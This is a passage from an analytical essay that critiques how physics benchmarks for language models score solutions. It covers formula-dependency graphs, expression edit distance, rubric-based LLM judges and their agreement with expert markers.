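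The theorem shows that the rule follows from the conditions, but not that physicists grade this way. The Minnesota instructors who gave a bare but correct solution as little as 4 out of 10 were refusing to credit steps they could not see, which breaks the second condition. The theorem also determines only which formulas receive credit, not how much each is worth. Zhao and colleagues exclude partial and approximate justifications from the start.

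### The comparison with experts

To compare the scores with human judgment, Zhao and colleagues sampled 70 problems, ten from each of seven areas of physics, with one solution to each by the LLM DeepSeek-V3. Two experts scored each solution independently, and a third settled cases where they differed substantially. The annotators included a gold medallist from the International Physics Olympiad and a physics PhD. The appendix on annotators describes the paper's student co-authors, so some of the experts were probably judging a method they had helped design.

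The agreement measure is Kendall's τb, which compares the order in which two graders rank the solutions. Seventy solutions form 2,415 pairs. A pair is concordant if the program and the experts agree on which solution is better, and discordant if they disagree. With n_c concordant and n_d discordant pairs:

τb = (n_c − n_d) / √[(n₀ − n₁)(n₀ − n₂)]

Here n₀ is the total number of pairs, n₁ is the number of pairs the program ties, and n₂ is the number the experts tie. The measure runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no association.

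Zhao and colleagues compared their method with an LLM judge and with PSAS-S, an LLM-based step scorer from the PhysReason benchmark. PSAS-S treats a solution as a sequence of steps and does not model which steps depend on which.

| Method | τb | p-value (normal approximation) | p-value (random reshuffling) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM-Physics | 0.346 | 0.00013 | 0.0001 |
| LLM judge | 0.294 | 0.0069 | 0.0060 |
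| PSAS-S | 0.213 | 0.022 | 0.021 |

If there were no ties, a τb of 0.346 would mean that the program and the experts ordered 67% of pairs the same way, compared with 50% by guessing. That is fairly weak agreement. The LLM judge's τb would correspond to 65%.

The p-values show only whether each method does better than chance, not whether one method beats another, so they don't support Zhao and colleagues' claim of clear superiority. The paper gives no confidence intervals, but the p-values imply standard errors of roughly 0.09 for PRISM-Physics and 0.11 for the LLM judge, both larger than the 0.05 gap between the two methods. A paired test could be more sensitive than this rough calculation suggests, because all the methods scored the same solutions, but Zhao and colleagues don't report one.

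The LLM judge was also at a disadvantage because it could only give 0 or 1, which leaves many pairs of solutions tied. If the experts' scores had no ties, even a pass-or-fail grader that perfectly separated the better half of the solutions from the worse half would reach only 0.71. The evaluation doesn't include an LLM that awards partial credit against a mark scheme, which would be a more relevant comparison.

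The biggest gap in the experiment is that it doesn't test the graph separately. Zhao and colleagues credit the better agreement to their handling of dependencies, but they don't report what strict matching or the prefix rule would have scored with the same formula matcher. The improvement over the LLM methods could therefore come from the graph, the matcher or the finer scale of marks.

The sample has other limits:

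- All the solutions came from one LLM, so the results may not carry over to students or to other models.
- Ten problems per area are too few to show whether the method works better in mechanics than in quantum mechanics.
- A rank correlation can't reveal bias.
- There is no figure for how well the two experts agreed with each other, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from the program. The paper doesn't give their marking instructions either.

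### When the solver never took the credited steps

Ancestor closure relies on the solver having reached the matched formula by valid steps. In the charge problem, part (a) asks for the charge density and part (b) for the total charge, which is zero. All 23 other formulas in the graph are ancestors of Q = 0, so under the published algorithm, which scores the graph as a whole, a solver who writes only "Q = 0" gets 24 out of 24, including full marks for a charge density they never gave. The software may score the two parts separately, but even then a lucky guess would earn full marks for part (b).

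A solution with two mistakes that cancel out is scored the same way. An example is the detailed stone-on-a-string solution that the Minnesota researchers showed to instructors. If the correct force were the final formula in the graph, that solution would score 100% despite its two visible mistakes, the same as the bare solution. Cambridge International's examiners would usually accept that result, but it makes the score useless for finding right answers with wrong reasoning.

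The program also cannot deduct marks for false statements, because it only looks for correct formulas. The LLM that solved the damped-oscillation problem derived the right value for the critical damping, R_c = 2√(Km), but then falsely claimed that no choice of starting conditions could make a system with heavier damping settle faster. Zhao and colleagues identify this as an error of physical understanding, but only in an analysis separate from the scoring.

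In the benchmark's main results, GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting scored 54.1% for steps and 29.4% for final answers. Zhao and colleagues conclude that final-answer scoring severely underestimates reasoning ability. However, a solution whose final answers all match automatically gets 100% for its steps, so step scoring can add credit to failed solutions but never remove it from successful ones. The comparison therefore would not show whether any correct answers rested on bad physics.

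The generosity helps in practice because it compensates for the formula matcher's mistakes. In the damping example, a match on the final answer restores credit for any earlier steps that the matcher missed because the LLM had introduced its own symbols. In the charge problem, a solver whose correct density doesn't match the faulty reference regains the credit by finding that the total charge is zero.

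Solvers who don't finish get no such help. Someone who starts the falling-stone problem with v² = u² + 2as and stops just before the answer gets no credit, because that equation isn't in the graph. An alternative route earns credit only from the point where it rejoins the reference.

The arrows can also be wrong. In the charge problem, the LLM recorded d(Are^(−br))/dr = A d(re^(−br))/dr as depending on three earlier formulas about the electric field, but the equation follows only from the rule that a constant can move outside a derivative. Because of these wrong arrows, a solver who writes this line gets credit for all three formulas.

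### Withholding credit when a prerequisite fails

Some recent work on rubrics takes the opposite approach and reduces the credit for a later step if an earlier one fails. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) developed such a rule for training LLMs in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*. In their setup, a judge model scores each response against a rubric, and the total becomes the training reward. They were concerned that a response could, for example, earn credit for using evidence even when the facts it relies on are wrong.

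They also draw a graph of prerequisites. For each criterion, the program starts with the judge's score p and discounts it for every prerequisite that the response probably failed:

q = p × Π[qⱼ + (1 − qⱼ)λⱼ]

The product runs over the prerequisites, and qⱼ is the adjusted score of prerequisite j. The retention factor λⱼ is the share of credit kept if the prerequisite fails completely. Lv and colleagues set it at 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 for a condition that determines whether a criterion applies at all. Setting every factor to 0 gives "hard gating", where failing one prerequisite removes all credit for the criteria that depend on it.

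In the five-formula graph, suppose a solver writes formulas 2, 3, 4 and 5 correctly but gets formula 1 wrong. The same work can earn anything from 40% to 100%:

| Rule | Credit for formulas 1 to 5 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor closure | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 100% |
| Strict matching | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 80% |
| Discounting, weak prerequisites | 0, 1, 0.6, 1, 0.84 | 69% |
| Discounting, strong prerequisites | 0, 1, 0.2, 1, 0.36 | 51% |
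| Hard gating | 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 | 40% |

Lv and colleagues tested the rule on medical, writing and legal tasks, but not on physics. They measured how good the trained models became, which is only indirect evidence about grading. One small model averaged 66.4 when training ignored the prerequisites, 72.6 with discounting and 64.0 with hard gating, so the harshest rule did worse than no rule. In 300 cases labelled by people, discounting removed most of the credit that depended on failed prerequisites. But where the prerequisites were met, discounting kept only 65% of the credit and hard gating kept 23%. Even the loss from discounting, about a third of properly earned marks, would be unacceptable in an exam.

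Hard gating and discounting conflict more basically with physics marking, because examiners who allow an error carried forward deliberately give credit after a failed step. The Cambridge candidate who multiplied wrongly earned four marks out of five, three of them on the next question. Suppose a judge correctly awards those three marks, and the wrong energy is the only prerequisite for each. Hard gating would reduce her score to 1 out of 5, and discounting would reduce it to 1.6 if the prerequisite is strong or 2.8 if it is weak.

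Lv and colleagues measure "leakage" as the credit that remains when a criterion is satisfied but its prerequisite is not. This candidate satisfied a criterion but not its prerequisite, so a grader who followed the Cambridge rule perfectly would score badly on their measure.

Ancestor closure doesn't help her either, because it passes credit back from later matches, and her later numbers don't match the reference. To carry an error forward, a program has to recalculate the later steps from the wrong value and compare her work with those results.

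Mark schemes do sometimes withhold credit for a failed prerequisite, as with Cambridge's method and answer marks. But the examiners choose which marks depend on which, and a numerical slip in one question doesn't cancel credit for sound work in the next. A graph could follow the same policy if it distinguished between needing the right method and needing the right number. The PRISM-Physics graphs can't make this distinction because they have only one kind of arrow. Lv and colleagues use weak and strong prerequisites, but these differ only in how much credit a step keeps when a prerequisite fails.

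Stricter rules make more sense for establishing a result than for measuring what a student can do. In a mathematical proof, a missing step may leave the theorem unproved however good the rest is. *PACE* (2026), which covers an AI agent for proving research conjectures, gives only partial credit to claims that depend on a missing prerequisite. It also accepts other routes, so if the reference proves C by way of B, a solver who proves it by way of D can still get full credit, as long as both steps are justified.

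Another option is to report a score and a level of completion separately. In *From Research Goals to Scientific Closure*, Mao, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 50 physics research tasks. An LLM grader scored each attempt on 20 criteria worth half a point each, and also assigned a level from 0 to 4 for how fully the attempt answered the research question. An unmet essential requirement limits the level, however high the score. One attempt to explain the deflection of electrons in a laser experiment scored 9.5 out of 10 but reached only level 3, because it did not establish whether its approximation held in the strongest fields. Of the 229 attempts that scored at least 8 points, 83 fell short of level 4.

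Five people with physics training checked a selection of the grader's decisions. They agreed with the grader on 81.8% of the criteria they checked, and on 75.9% of those linked to the level. Mao and colleagues chose these criteria partly for their importance, so the figures don't estimate agreement across the whole rubric. The reviewers also did not assign levels independently.

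## Expression edit distance

Expression edit distance (EED) gives partial credit for near misses, based on how many changes would turn the correct formula into the submitted one. A formula matcher, by contrast, gives each formula full credit or none. If a problem asks for the speed of a falling stone, √(2gh), the matcher gives zero to both √(gh) and mgh.

*PHYBench* (Qiu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) introduced expression edit distance (EED) with a benchmark of 500 physics problems for LLMs, ranging from high school to Olympiad level. EED compares the final answer with the reference answer and ignores the derivation, so any partial credit is an inference about the working.

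### How PHYBench scores a wrong answer

Every PHYBench answer must be a single symbolic expression, such as 2mg + 4mv₀²/l, not an equation or a rounded decimal. The scoring program takes the LaTeX expression from the box at the end of the solution, removes formatting commands and converts the rest for SymPy, the algebra library. It assumes that every symbol is positive and simplifies the answer and the reference separately. If an equivalence test then finds them equal, the answer scores 100. An answer that the program can't process scores 0.

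For any other answer, the program builds an expression tree for each formula. Each number, variable, function and operation is one node. The tree for 2L sin(ωt) has seven:

```
×
├── 2
├── L
└── sin
    └── ×
        ├── ω
        └── t
```

The program can insert, delete or relabel a node. The edit distance is the smallest number of these edits needed to turn the reference tree into the answer's tree. The Zhang–Shasha algorithm calculates the distances between small branches first and combines them to find the edit distance, so it doesn't have to try every sequence of edits.

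The relative distance r is the edit distance divided by the number of nodes in the reference tree. The score is then:

- 100 if r = 0
- 60 − 100r if r is between 0 and 0.6
- 0 if r is larger

Qiu and colleagues illustrate the edits with a change from 2L sin(ωt) to 2L sin(2ωt). This takes one edit, inserting a 2 under the lower multiplication sign, so r = 1/7 and the score is 60 − 14.3 = 45.7.

This count and those below follow SymPy's convention, which puts all the factors of a product under one multiplication sign, treats subtraction as adding a multiple of −1, and treats division as multiplying by a negative power. Qiu and colleagues, however, describe the operations as binary, meaning that each joins two things. With binary multiplication, the reference would have eight nodes and the change would need a second multiplication sign as well as the 2, so r would be 2/8 and the score 35.

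A wrong answer always scores below 60, however small the mistake. A plain number has only one node, so changing it gives r = 1 and a score of 0. The Cambridge candidate who earned four marks out of five after a multiplication slip would score 0 on both of her numerical answers.

There is a discount for inserting or deleting a whole branch. Physicists often add up terms that describe separate effects, and Qiu and colleagues wanted a solver who misses one effect to keep more credit for the others. Inserting or deleting a branch of x nodes costs:

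min(x, 0.6(x − 5) + 5)

The first five nodes cost the full amount and each further node costs 0.6. (The main text of the paper says that the whole branch costs 60% of the usual amount, which doesn't match this formula.) One of their examples is an electric potential with three terms, for an external field, a charge and a dipole:

V = −E₀r cos θ + Q/(4πε₀r) + p cos θ/(8πεr²)

As written, the expression has 33 nodes, 14 of them in the dipole term. An answer that omits this term has an edit distance of 10.4 instead of 14, so it scores 28.5 instead of 17.6.

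### Small edits and serious mistakes

Suppose the correct answer is the total energy of a mass on a spring, ½mv² + ½kx². Its tree has 13 nodes. The table shows how EED would score four wrong answers, assuming the remaining branches stay in the same order.

| Answer | Mistake | Edit cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½mv² + kx² | Spring energy doubled | 1 | 52.3 |
| ½mv² − ½kx² | Wrong sign | 1 | 52.3 |
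| ½mv² + ½Iω² | Energy of a spinning object used for the spring | 2 | 44.6 |
| ½mv² | Spring energy missing | 6.6 | 9.2 |

The sign error scores the same as the factor-of-two error, although subtracting the spring energy gives a quantity that isn't conserved as the mass oscillates. The third solver used the wrong law but scores almost five times as much as the fourth, who got the kinetic energy right but left out the spring energy. A physicist might reasonably give those two similar marks, or mark the fourth higher after reading the working.

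EED also doesn't check units. If a solver writes GMm/r for the gravitational force instead of GMm/r², only one exponent differs and the answer scores 45.7, even though it has units of energy rather than force. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that treating all nodes equally does not account for whether an expression is physically plausible, and they suggest adding a check on units.

On the project's website, Qiu, Guo and colleagues interpret scores between 30 and 60 as coefficient errors and scores below 30 as structural errors. The spring example doesn't fit this rule, because the wrong law scores 44.6.

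The score can also depend on how the formulas are written. The tension in the cable of a lift accelerating upwards is m(g + a), and a solver who gets the direction wrong might write m(g − a).

- If both formulas are factorised, the reference has five nodes and the answer needs two more, a multiplication sign and a −1. The score is 20.
- If both are expanded, as mg + ma and mg − ma, the reference has seven nodes. The second term already has a multiplication sign, so the answer needs only the −1, and the score is 45.7.
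- If the reference is factorised and the answer is expanded, the answer's tree has three more nodes than the reference's five. That requires at least three edits, so the score is 0.

Simplification should put both versions of this example in factorised form. But SymPy's simplify function relies on rules of thumb and doesn't guarantee that two longer formulas will end up in the same form. This matters less for correct answers, because the equivalence test comes first.

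### Telling models apart

Qiu and colleagues' main evidence for EED is a statistical comparison with right-or-wrong scoring on 19 models and model settings. They resampled the results 1,000 times to estimate the uncertainty in each average score, then divided each uncertainty by its average to get a relative uncertainty. They define sample efficiency as the square of the ratio of the two methods' relative uncertainties. They report that EED improves it by 204% on average, so 500 problems scored with EED distinguish between models about as well as 1,500 marked right or wrong.

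Much of this improvement comes from EED's higher scores. The LLM DeepSeek-R1 averaged 24.9 with right-or-wrong scoring and 37.8 with EED, while the uncertainty fell only from 1.71 to 1.59 points. Adding 13 points to every score would have reduced the relative uncertainty by nearly as much without adding any information about the models.

To separate two models, what matters is the gap between their scores compared with the uncertainty in that gap. Using the published figures and treating the models' uncertainties as independent, as Qiu and colleagues do:

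| Models compared | Gap ÷ uncertainty, right or wrong | Gap ÷ uncertainty, EED | Equivalent increase in problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 1.2 times |
| DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o | 9.0 | 11.6 | 1.7 times |

EED does help here, but by much less than a factor of three. Qiu and colleagues recognise part of the problem. When they raised the maximum score for a wrong answer from 60 to 70, the average efficiency rose to 424% of that of right-or-wrong scoring, which they call an artefact of moving imperfect scores closer to full marks. The rankings are more robust than the efficiency figure. Most models moved by at most one place across the settings they tried, and EED ranked the models almost exactly as right-or-wrong scoring did.

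A metric can separate models reliably without agreeing with graders, as a program that awarded points for tidy LaTeX might. Qiu and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for EED, but it assumes that a wrong answer's score rises steadily as the solver's ability approaches the difficulty of the problem. A comparison with physicists' marks would need to test whether formulas closer to the correct one come from better physics.

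### CMPhysBench and other types of answer

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *CMPhysBench*, adapted EED for 520 problems in condensed matter physics, the study of solids and liquids. Their Scalable Expression Edit Distance (SEED) uses the same formula to turn r into a score but accepts more kinds of answer:

- **Equations.** The program moves everything to one side and compares the resulting expressions.
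- **Tuples.** For an answer with several parts, such as (x, y, z) = (0, 1, 1), it scores each part and takes the average.
- **Intervals.** It multiplies each endpoint by a symbol that shows whether the endpoint is included, then averages the scores for the two ends.
- **Inequalities.** It moves everything to one side and keeps track of operations that reverse the inequality sign.
- **Matrices, vectors and derivatives.** These get their own types of node in the tree.
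- **Numbers.** It converts units, reads scientific notation and allows for rounding.

The program also cleans up the LaTeX more thoroughly. Some integrals and nested sums remain difficult for it.

One worked example is an equation from a model of magnetic impurities in a metal. The reference has 13 nodes. The first wrong answer adds a stray symbol to the left-hand side, which takes one edit and scores 60 − 100/13, or about 52. The second replaces the whole left-hand side with zero, which takes nine edits and scores 0. The original EED gave both answers 100, probably because it compared only the right-hand sides, which were identical. A score of 52 is also generous, because each correct term in the equation is a product of an energy and a Green's function (which describes how a system responds to a disturbance), so a single symbol of either kind has the wrong units.

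Like any check based on subtraction, the rule for equations can mark a correct equation wrong if it is rearranged. Suppose the reference is F = ma and a solver writes a = F/m. SEED would compare F − ma, which has six nodes, with a − F/m. Turning one into the other takes four edits, so r = 0.67 and the published rule gives a score of 0.

Intervals have a similar problem when an endpoint is zero. Wang and colleagues use [0, 1) as an example of an interval answer. Multiplying zero by either symbol gives zero, so the program can't distinguish [0, 1) from (0, 1) unless it handles this case separately.

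### What a near miss says about the working

An earlier version of the *CMPhysBench* paper (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) includes several full solutions with their scores. These examples show that a nearly correct answer can reveal very little about the derivation.

One problem asks for the lifetime of a particle that decays into two identical lighter particles. The correct answer is τ = 8πM²/(μ²√(M² − 4m²)), where M is the mass of the decaying particle, m is the mass of each lighter particle, and μ is the strength of the interaction. The expression tree for this answer has 20 nodes. DeepSeek-V3 wrote 16 instead of 8, which takes one edit to correct and gives a score of 55, matching the published score. Its derivation was worse than the score suggests, because it used μ instead of 2μ for the decay amplitude and later dropped a factor of π/M between two lines.

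OpenAI's o3 made the same mistake with the amplitude but did the rest correctly, so it got 32 instead of 8. A physicist marking the working would probably prefer o3's solution, although its answer is further from the correct value. Under the published formula both should score 55, because changing 8 to 32 is also a single edit. However, o3's printed score is 77.5, which should be impossible for a wrong answer. That is exactly halfway between 55 and 100, so the software may have treated the answer as having two parts and averaged their scores.

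Another problem is to find how high a liquid rises between the plates of a capacitor. The reference is h = (ε − 1)E²/(8πρg), and DeepSeek-V3 answered h = ε₀(ε − 1)E²/(2ρg). Its answer is correct in SI units, while the reference uses Gaussian units, in which 1/(4π) takes the place of ε₀. The instructions prohibited new symbols, so a grader might deduct something for ε₀. SEED gave the answer 36.5, which corresponds to four edits in a tree of 17 nodes. Another model also scored 36.5 with a derivation that the paper calls "fundamentally incorrect". The comment printed beside DeepSeek-V3's answer also classifies it as a conceptual error, so the problem is not confined to the distance calculation.

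Even a wrong coefficient often reflects a mistake in the physics. In another CMPhysBench problem, the correct density of electron states in a two-dimensional gas is m/(πħ²). DeepSeek-R1 answered m/(2πħ²) because it left out spin, which allows two electrons in each state. The published formula scores this answer 47.5, in the range that the PHYBench website associates with coefficient errors.

Qiu and colleagues' own error analysis supports the same conclusion. They located the first mistake in solutions by seven models to 50 problems, and attributed most of these mistakes to the reasoning that follows the initial reading of the problem. Of these reasoning mistakes, only 1% to 13% for each model came from manipulating existing equations. The rest came from introducing a wrong equation, for example by assuming that angular momentum is conserved when it isn't. These results make it risky to assume,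 as Qiu and colleagues do, that a wrong coefficient is a minor computational error that preserves the "physical essence" of a solution.

### Comparisons with human judgement

Qiu and colleagues don't compare EED with marks from physicists. PHYBench's human baseline comes from students solving the problems. The 81 students submitted 559 valid answers, of which 61.9% were right. The average EED score for all the valid answers was 70.4, which implies that the wrong ones averaged about 22 points. These scores don't show whether a physicist would have given similar credit.

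Wang and colleagues did compare SEED with expert judgement, but only on whether answers were right or wrong. The experts labelled each answer 1 or 0. The researchers then converted a SEED score of 100 to 1 and every lower score to 0, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two sets of labels:

| Automated method | Correlation with expert labels |
|---|---|
| SEED, converted to right or wrong | 0.90 |
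| GPT-4o as a judge | 0.56 |
| xVerify, a model trained to check answers | 0.51 |
| Rule-based checker from the OlympiadBench benchmark | 0.41 |

They also tested the original EED, whose correlation was lower than SEED's and higher than the rule-based checker's.

A correlation of 0.90 is good evidence that SEED recognises correct answers. If a fifth of the answers were right and the program wrongly accepted as many answers as it wrongly rejected, it would be wrong on about 3% of them. But Wang and colleagues don't give the sample size for this comparison, and the 2025 version describes the sample only as a diverse set of model responses.

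The comparison doesn't test partial credit, because the researchers converted scores of 55, 36.5 and 0 all to 0 before calculating the correlation. Wang and colleagues nevertheless attribute the high correlation partly to SEED's support for partial credit. The 2025 version describes the same 0.90 as a correlation with "human expert ratings" and doesn't mention the conversion, so readers could easily take it as evidence that the partial scores match experts' marks. The paper also reports 98% agreement with experts on 300 answers, but that figure is for GPT-4o's analysis of errors.

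Some evidence from a related task suggests that people's judgements follow tree distance. *Rethinking Symbolic Regression Datasets and Benchmarks for Scientific Discovery* (Matsubara, Chiba and colleagues, 2022) used a normalised tree edit distance to evaluate programs that look for physical laws in data. In its user study, this distance correlated with human judgements significantly more than an existing measure did. But these programs produce a formula without a written derivation, so the study could not test whether a small distance indicates good working.

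## Language models scoring machine-written solutions step by step

A language model can read the prose of a solution as well as its formulas, so it can credit a sound argument that a formula matcher would miss. Researchers who test language models on physics therefore often have another language model grade the solutions.

Most of these graders use one of two designs. In fixed-list grading, someone decides in advance what a good solution should contain, and the grader looks for each item, so the score measures how much of the expected work the solver did. In own-step grading, the grader divides the submitted solution into steps and rates each one. This score measures how much of the submitted work is right, and it depends on how the grader divides the steps.

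### Grading against a fixed list

In *HIPHO*, Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from 13 physics Olympiad exams held in 2024 and 2025. Seven of the exams came with official mark schemes. The researchers rewrote each scheme as a list of criteria, each giving a number of points and the condition for earning them.

A conventional program compares the final answer with the official one, and if it finds no match, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash decides whether the two are equivalent. The model also marks the steps, with a separate request for each criterion. Each request contains the problem, the solution and that one criterion, and the model must reply with a single number. The program adds up these numbers and, if an exam has several official solutions, uses the marking scheme that gives the highest total.

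The score for a problem is the higher of the answer score and the step score. A correct answer therefore earns full marks even if the reasoning is wrong, as it usually does under Cambridge International's rules. As in PRISM-Physics, step marks can only raise the score.

Marking one criterion at a time makes some grading rules hard to apply. A grader that sees only one criterion can't determine whether the solver has already lost a mark for the same slip, or whether this mark depends on an earlier one. The published instructions require the model to apply the criterion strictly and don't cover errors carried forward. If a criterion gave a mark for a kinetic energy of 0.017 J, the Cambridge candidate who carried a wrong value into that question could easily lose it. When the model replies with only a number, a physicist also has no explanation of the mark to check.

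*PhysScope* (2026) also uses a fixed mark scheme, but the grader receives the whole scheme at once. The grader must give a mark for each component and cite specific evidence for that mark. The instructions say not to penalise the same arithmetic error more than once and not to credit work that the solver didn't write down, which puts the burden of proof on the solver. If the reference contradicts itself or the solution is too ambiguous to mark, the grader must refer the case to a person. These rules settle several questions on which physicists differ, although a model may not always follow them.

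Many problems have a worked solution but no official mark scheme, so some graders use the steps of the reference solution as the marking criteria. *PhysReason* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,200 problems, includes a framework that scores the final answer and the steps separately. Its problems take 8.1 steps on average, and the hard ones 15.6. If every step counted equally, one misjudged step would change the score by about 12 percentage points on an average problem and 6 on a hard one. In the PRISM-Physics comparison, the PhysReason step scorer agreed less well with experts than a simple LLM judge did.

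*OmniPhys* (2026), a benchmark drawn from Chinese educational materials, instructs the grading model to divide the standard solution into key steps as it marks. Unless the software stores that division, two solutions to the same problem could be marked against different numbers of steps. The instructions are also vague about correct answers without any working. The model should usually penalise them, but give full marks if the problem is trivial. This leaves it without a clear rule for marking such answers, an issue on which the Minnesota instructors disagreed.

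### HiPhO's check against a physicist's marks

Yu and colleagues compared their step scores with a human expert's marks on one exam, the theory paper of the 2024 International Physics Olympiad (IPhO). The expert marked one attempt each by Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o then marked the steps of the same solutions.

| Part of exam | Gemini 2.5 Pro: expert | Gemini 2.5 Pro: Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro: GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4: expert | Claude Sonnet 4: Flash | Claude Sonnet 4: GPT-4o |
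|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 1B | 4.4 | 6.0 | 4.4 | 3.7 | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| 2A | 5.2 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 4.5 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| 2B | 4.3 | 3.8 | 2.2 | 3.4 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| 3A | 4.1 | 4.3 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| 3B | 3.8 | 2.8 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| Total | 24.8 | 24.6 | 18.9 | 18.7 | 18.3 | 14.3 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash's totals were 0.2 and 0.4 points below the expert's, while GPT-4o's were 5.9 and 4.4 points below. Yu and colleagues conclude that Gemini 2.5 Flash is much closer to human marking. Its totals clearly are, but much of that closeness comes from errors on individual parts that cancel when added up. Flash gave Gemini 2.5 Pro's solutions 1.6 points too many on part 1B and 1.0 too few on part 3B.

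Calculated part by part, the mean absolute difference (MAD) is 0.52 points for Flash and 0.88 for GPT-4o. With 29.3 points available across six parts, that is about 11% and 18% of the average maximum per part. Flash is still better, but only by a factor of 1.7, compared with a factor of 17 when calculated from the totals. The two graders in the German Olympiad study differed by 4.5% to 15.2%, depending on the problem.

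The two LLM graders also made different kinds of errors. GPT-4o was too strict on ten of the twelve part scores. Adding 0.86 points to each would remove its bias and reduce its MAD to 0.66, though that figure is optimistic because the correction was fitted to the same twelve scores. Flash was too generous on five parts and too strict on five, so no fixed correction would help much. GPT-4o was slightly generous, however, when Tang and colleagues had it mark students' answers about a thrown stone.

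This is very little evidence for a benchmark that reports scores for 30 models on 13 exams. With one exam and a single run by each solver, we can't tell how much the gaps would vary on another exam or another attempt. No second person marked the solutions, so we don't know how much two physicists would have differed. The comparison also tests only the step score, although the benchmark reports the higher of the step and answer scores. Taking the higher one would raise Gemini 2.5 Pro's total to at least 25.1, slightly above the expert's.

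### Rating the solver's own steps

Own-step grading avoids one of the main weaknesses of a fixed list, which is that a correct solution may take a route that isn't on the list. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *PHYSELITE*, chose it for this reason for a benchmark of 11,586 Olympiad-level problems. Three LLM judges, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, each identify the main steps in a solution and give every step one of three grades:

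- 1 if the physics and mathematics are correct
- 0.5 if the idea is right but the step contains a local slip, lacks a condition or is incomplete
- 0 if the step is wrong, invalid or irrelevant

Each judge's score is the average of its step grades, and the process score is the average over the three judges.

In one published example, the solver has to find the thickness of a transparent film from a graph of how much light it transmits at each frequency. The graph has regularly spaced peaks, and the thickness is d = c/(2nΔν), where c is the speed of light, n is the film's refractive index and Δν is the spacing between peaks. Claude Opus 4.6 derived this formula correctly but misread the graph. It took the spacing to be 10 THz when the correct value was about 2.35 THz, and got a thickness of 11.5 μm instead of about 50 μm. GPT-5.2 graded the steps as follows:

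| Step | Grade |
|---|---|
| 1. Identify interference and the transmission peaks | 1 |
| 2. Derive the frequencies of the peaks | 1 |
| 3. Derive the spacing between peaks | 1 |
| 4. Read the spacing from the graph | 0 |
| 5. Calculate the thickness | 0.5 |

The average is 0.70. A mark scheme might give a similar result, but it treats missing work very differently. Xu and colleagues have no explicit rule for unattempted steps, so a solver who derived the formula and then stopped would have three correct steps out of three. A judge might mark the last step down as incomplete, but one that followed the averaging rule would give 1.00, a higher score than that of the solver who went on and misread the graph. A mark scheme's fixed list would withhold the marks for the spacing and the thickness in either case.

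The grading also has no explicit rule for an error carried forward, and GPT-5.2 treated two such cases differently. In the film problem, step 5 is a correct calculation from a wrong spacing, and GPT-5.2 gave it half credit. In another published case, about a gas taken through a cycle, an LLM wrote 27P₀/4 instead of 21P₀/4 in an expression for heat, then integrated the wrong expression correctly. GPT-5.2 gave the integration 0. Examiners commonly carry the error forward, which would give both later steps full credit and raise the film solution from 0.70 to 0.80 and the gas solution from 0.50 to 0.70.

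### What happens when the grader divides the solution differently

The film solution shows how much own-step grading depends on the division. Its three correct derivation steps could just as well be one step, "derive the formula for thickness", or six. Claude found the spacing by estimating six or seven peaks in a 60 THz range and then dividing, so a judge could also treat the misreading as two steps. The table gives the score for the same solution under different divisions, assuming that a judge who splits the misreading gives both halves 0:

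| Division | Step grades | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Derivation in one step, misreading in two | 1, 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.38 |
| Derivation in one step | 1, 0, 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Derivation in three steps, misreading in two | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.58 |
| GPT-5.2's division | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0.5 | 0.70 |
| Derivation in six steps | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0.5 | 0.81 |

The score more than doubles although the solver's work hasn't changed. If a judge splits each of the three correct steps into k smaller ones, the score is:

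(3k + 0.5) / (3k + 2)

This approaches 1 as k grows. A solver could therefore raise its score by writing out trivial algebra line by line, if the judge treated each line as a step. The instruction to pick out major steps should limit this, but it doesn't define how large a major step is.

With a fixed list, the number of lines in a solution doesn't affect its score. If a scheme gives three marks for the formula, one for the spacing and one for the thickness, deriving the formula earns three marks whether it takes two lines or twenty. Whoever writes the scheme can still choose the weights poorly, as the 24-formula sample from PRISM-Physics showed, but the same weights apply to every solver.

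The way solutions divide into steps can affect comparisons between LLMs that write in different styles. In the main results of Xu and colleagues, Grok 4.2 got 33.7% of final answers right and had a process score of 47.6 out of 100, while Claude Opus 4.6 got 28.1% right and scored 49.6 for process. Claude may have reasoned better on problems it failed, but its two-point lead could also come from solutions that divide into more correct steps. Claude was also one of the three judges, and the main scores average all three. In a separate experiment with calculation tools, the researchers excluded the judge from the same family as the solver.

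The position of the first error also depends on how a solution is divided into steps. Xu and colleagues report that Claude's first error came at step 2.48 on average and GPT-4o's at step 1.57, which they interpret as stronger models getting further into the derivation before failing. In the film problem, the same misreading is at step 2 if the derivation counts as one step and at step 7 if it counts as six. Stronger models probably do get further, but step numbers measure how much further only if the steps are similar in size.

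### What PhysElite's validation measured

Xu and colleagues provide far more human marking than HiPhO does. Experts graded 800 LLM solutions, and a second expert independently graded 400 of them. Agreement between the two experts was 0.95, while agreement between pairs of LLM judges ranged from 0.81 to 0.87. The paper doesn't define "agreement", which could mean the share of steps with the same grade, the share of solutions with nearly the same score, or a correlation. Each judge also divides the solution into steps separately, so the steps would have to be aligned before matching grades could be counted.

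The comparison between machine and human uses a clearer measure, the MAD between the average of the three judges' scores and the human score, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Subject | MAD | Type of answer | MAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanics | 0.06 | Numerical value | 0.07 |
| Electromagnetism | 0.08 | Equation | 0.08 |
| Thermodynamics | 0.09 | Symbolic expression | 0.09 |
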